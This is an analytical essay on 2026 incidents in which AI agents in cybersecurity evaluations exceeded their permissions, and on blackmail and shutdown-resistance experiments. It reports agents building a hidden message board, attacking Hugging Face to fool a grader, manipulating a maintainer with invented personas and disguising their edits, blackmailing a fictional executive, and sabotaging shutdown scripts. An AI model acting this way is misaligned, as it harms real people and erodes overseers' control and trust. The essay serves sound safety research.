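In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a collection of 898 challenges that each require an agent to break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI switched off several of its usual safeguards to find the limits of what the models could do. It intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

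Some agents found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, counts roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nearly all the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. A week later, OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own.

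METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated grader worked so that they could fool it. They expected the grader to read their transcripts and reject any solution reached by the wrong route. Initially, the agents had appeared to be stealing answers, as Fortune (2026) reported in late July. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

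METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tagged their motives, allowing several per agent. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as seeking credentials or shared infrastructure. The main motive was understanding the grader for about 60 percent of the agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent. The agents spent days trying to defeat a kind of grader that OpenAI did not use.

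These figures are rough. There were far too many transcripts for people to read, so METR had AI agents do most of the tagging and didn't have time to check the results closely. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that the model was misleading METR.

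The agents were usually stuck. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) have never been solved by any model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. ExploitGym's designers hadn't intended to include impossible tasks, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited.

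In the reasoning they wrote while they worked, many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because this would be manipulating a real person. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

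The agents clearly went beyond what they were permitted to do in pursuing their task, but it is less clear what the task was. The prompt told each agent to use one specified flaw and said that other methods would fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That is right if the goal was to exploit the flaw, but the goal may have been to get a passing grade, in which case the agents pursued it with great persistence.

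### Did the agents know their targets were real?

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. Each model had been looking for hidden data in a fictional network. The prompt said that there was no internet access, but the models had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test.

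Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a harmful software package that 15 real systems ran. It had noted beforehand that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
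- **An internal test model** scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. It later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and that models which continued after recognising a real system did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge. Its account of Opus 4.7 only partly supports this explanation, because it describes the model reasoning that way in two of the four runs. In the other two, the model may have made the same assumption without writing it down, or it may have continued regardless of whether the system was part of the challenge.

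The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models in July 2026. The institute intended the agents to have internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

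In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

AISI had misconfigured some of the prompts, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it can't yet say when they understood they were acting in the real world.

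The nine runs by Mythos 5 probably shouldn't count as nine separate decisions to break the rules, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent.

There is strong evidence that agents pursue tasks beyond their permissions. It comes from real events, at least four organisations investigated, and at least five models behaved this way. The main limitation is that all of these agents had been told to break into something, which is a very different assignment from a coding agent's task of fixing auth.ts.

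However, OpenAI's review of its training runs suggests that the behaviour isn't confined to hacking. In May, an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't reach tried to compromise an internal server to get them. Another agent had to publish a post on a mock social network and make it show a particular update time. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent took full control of the machine and changed the time, and training rewarded it for succeeding.

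### Blackmail and shutdown

The best-known tests of whether models will protect a goal are Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" experiments of June 2025. Anthropic gave sixteen models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the model's assigned goal was to promote American industry. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

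Explicit instructions against such behavior made blackmail less common but didn't end it. Models also sometimes blackmailed the executive when the replacement would have had the same goal, which is harder to explain as an attempt to protect that goal. This might reflect a tendency to avoid being shut down. It might equally reflect the story, in which a secret affair, a deadline and only one obvious way to apply pressure make blackmail an easily predicted next step.

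Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This is some evidence against the second explanation, because a model that was just completing the story would be less likely to behave differently in the two cases. But the runs were grouped by the model's own judgement, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. It also isn't very reassuring if a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

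The shutdown experiments were simpler. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models:

1. The model works through a series of simple problems, using a command to request each one.
2. Partway through, it learns that its next request will trigger a script that shuts it down.
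3. Its instructions tell it to allow the shutdown, in wording that varies between trials.
4. If it manages to answer further problems anyway, the researchers count this as resistance.

Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged their own shutdown so that they could finish their tasks. The strictest prompt said that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". This reduced resistance in most models, but according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93 percent to 97 percent.

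Researchers at Google DeepMind thought ambiguous instructions caused the resistance to shutdown. A model told both to finish its problems and to allow a shutdown can't do both, and may misjudge which matters more. Their paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's set-up and found a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal. When the researchers told Gemini that complying with shutdown came first, it stopped resisting.

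That explains Gemini's resistance but not that of Grok 4, which resisted almost every time under an instruction that is hard to misread. But neither result is good evidence of a survival instinct. Researchers on both sides have since agreed that much of the behaviour comes from something like a drive to finish the task. In later tests where no task conflicted with the shutdown, models complied every time.

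Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. An agent strategically protecting its goal would have no reason to respond differently depending on where the instruction appeared, so this looks more like a quirk in how models weigh different parts of their input.

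But a drive to finish the task still gives a model a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't answer the remaining problems if it isn't running. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale. The model didn't need a long-term goal, because sabotaging the shutdown script takes only a moment and even a few unanswered problems can make that worthwhile.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) considers how far these results generalise and separates three claims: some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, some future systems probably will too, and some future systems will resist even when their actions would lead to existential catastrophe. The experiments bear most directly on the first claim. The paper adds that, excluding one model, most of the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

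Laboratory experiments provide good evidence that some models will disobey an instruction in order to protect an assigned task, but how often they do so depends heavily on the model and the wording. The incidents of 2026 add little to this evidence. AISI, for example, ended its runs from outside within an hour of the alert, so the runs didn't test whether its agents would obey an order to stop.

### Looking for a goal that outlasts the session

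None of these cases clearly shows a model pursuing the same goal across unrelated sessions, though the attack on Hugging Face comes closest.

OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes since May, in training runs on quite different tasks. On 6 July OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the shared server, which erased the old messages. By 8 July agents had built a new message board by a different method. Finding a new way to get help after losing the old one is what one would expect from a system that pursues an outcome rather than repeating a routine.

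OpenAI thinks its training encouraged this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and was rewarded. During one of the research model's training runs, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but agents increasingly used it for serious purposes such as sharing data.

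The agents reached for forbidden tools as a means to some other goal. Every one of them had been given a graded task, so they could have done this, and taken an interest in the grader, without any goal besides the assigned one. If the model also had a goal of its own, the best candidate is getting a passing grade. The agents' interest in the grader is some evidence for this, and it would fit Christiano's suggestion that trained systems may come to have reward, or something that regularly accompanies it, as a goal.

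**Sacrifices for other agents.** Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, to get information for the others. One agent with a very large budget left wrote that stopping early would help the team but might forfeit its own chance, and then agreed to stop. An agent that cared only about its own task wouldn't obviously do this.

There are more ordinary explanations. Many of the volunteers believed their own task was already lost. METR points out that agents may have taken requests on the message board as instructions. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes this training led them to cooperate elsewhere. A tendency to help other agents would look more like the model's own goal if it appeared in sessions that gave no reason for it. Such a goal would be a problem for any company that uses one agent to supervise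 another. The sacrifices are also evidence against the idea that these agents valued survival for its own sake.

**Agents have passed work to one another.** The agent that started the message board wrote up its findings for a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then handed out work to hundreds of other agents. AISI's agents also picked up what an earlier agent had left behind. In both cases the project continued after the session that began it had ended. But it survived as text, and the agents that continued it had the same assignment or a similar one.

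The way the attack ended also suggests that it depended on the running agents and their messages. Early on 12 July many agents stopped at once, and METR couldn't establish why. All eleven agents METR identified as the main coordinators were gone by then, and activity soon fell. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, some waited for their access to return.

Nobody has looked properly for a goal that would appear in unrelated sessions. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour arose in training. METR also couldn't question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Anthropic said it saw no such goal, but it based this on transcripts of hacking exercises, where a model with the goal of passing tests would look much the same as one that was only doing its assignment.

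### Faulty tests or early warnings?

One reading is that the tests were badly specified. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, Anthropic's had false information about the internet, and some of AISI's had faulty prompts. All the agents had been told to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

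The best support for this reading is an experiment OpenAI ran afterwards. The company measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym, then repeated the test with the scaffold and system prompt that customers get in Codex. In preliminary results, the rate could fall by more than 99 percent, which suggests that the original instructions were a large part of the problem.

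But the experiment is OpenAI's own, and customers write bad instructions too. They ask for things that can't be done, forget to mention limits and give agents the wrong files. The reading also doesn't easily explain the agents that wrote down that they were out of bounds and continued. Making the boundary clearer would have given them no new information, although a stronger instruction might still have changed what they did.

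The other reading is that these are early cases of what the risk arguments predicted. Agents with many different tasks sought the same things: credentials, infrastructure, information about whoever was judging them, and ways to hide what they had done. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had a harder task or did more reasoning, so the problem could grow as companies make agents more persistent. One of the METR report's investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls the attack "a major warning shot".

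This reading fits instrumental convergence well, but the agents differed from the classical picture in important ways. They often reasoned about getting past automated checks, yet METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. They wanted access to Hugging Face mainly for what it might reveal about the grader. The agent that had organised much of the message board's earlier work also hoped to find a link from Hugging Face to the programs that agents had been told to attack. It seemed to lose interest when nobody found one, though its transcript ends soon afterwards. An agent that valued power in general would have had good reason to stay interested.

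The two readings are compatible up to a point. The risk arguments have always included badly specified goals, as in Russell's story about curing cancer. They disagree about what happens next. If the tests were the main problem, careful instructions and solvable tasks should nearly eliminate the behaviour, including in stronger models. If these are early cases, some of it should remain whenever a rule stands between a capable agent and its goal, and more training on results should make it worse. Several tests could help to decide:

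- **Give the same agent solvable and impossible versions of a task**, with the same clearly stated limits. AISI's runs partly did this by accident, but there were too few of them and they influenced one another.
- **Remove the grade.** Tell the agent halfway through that nobody will score its work, and see whether it still tries to find out how the grader works.
- **Withdraw the task** and leave the agent with the access it has gained. An agent that only wanted to finish its assignment should have no further use for that access.
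- **Start unrelated sessions** in which credentials or other agents' messages are within reach but of no help with the task.
- **Compare versions of the model from different stages of training.** If the behaviour grows as training rewards it, and then carries over to tasks of another sort, training has produced more than a local trick.

METR has asked for investigations of this kind. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to find out after an incident whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fix addresses the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but its investigators had six days at OpenAI.

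So far, the evidence on whether newer models are better at staying within their instructions is mixed. In Anthropic's incidents, only the newest model stopped when it recognised a real target, though the company warns against reading much into three cases. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI says the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its scope in internal tests. Outsiders don't know what the model had to do in those tests, so they can't tell whether it overreached on its tasks, resisted an instruction to stop, or did something new.
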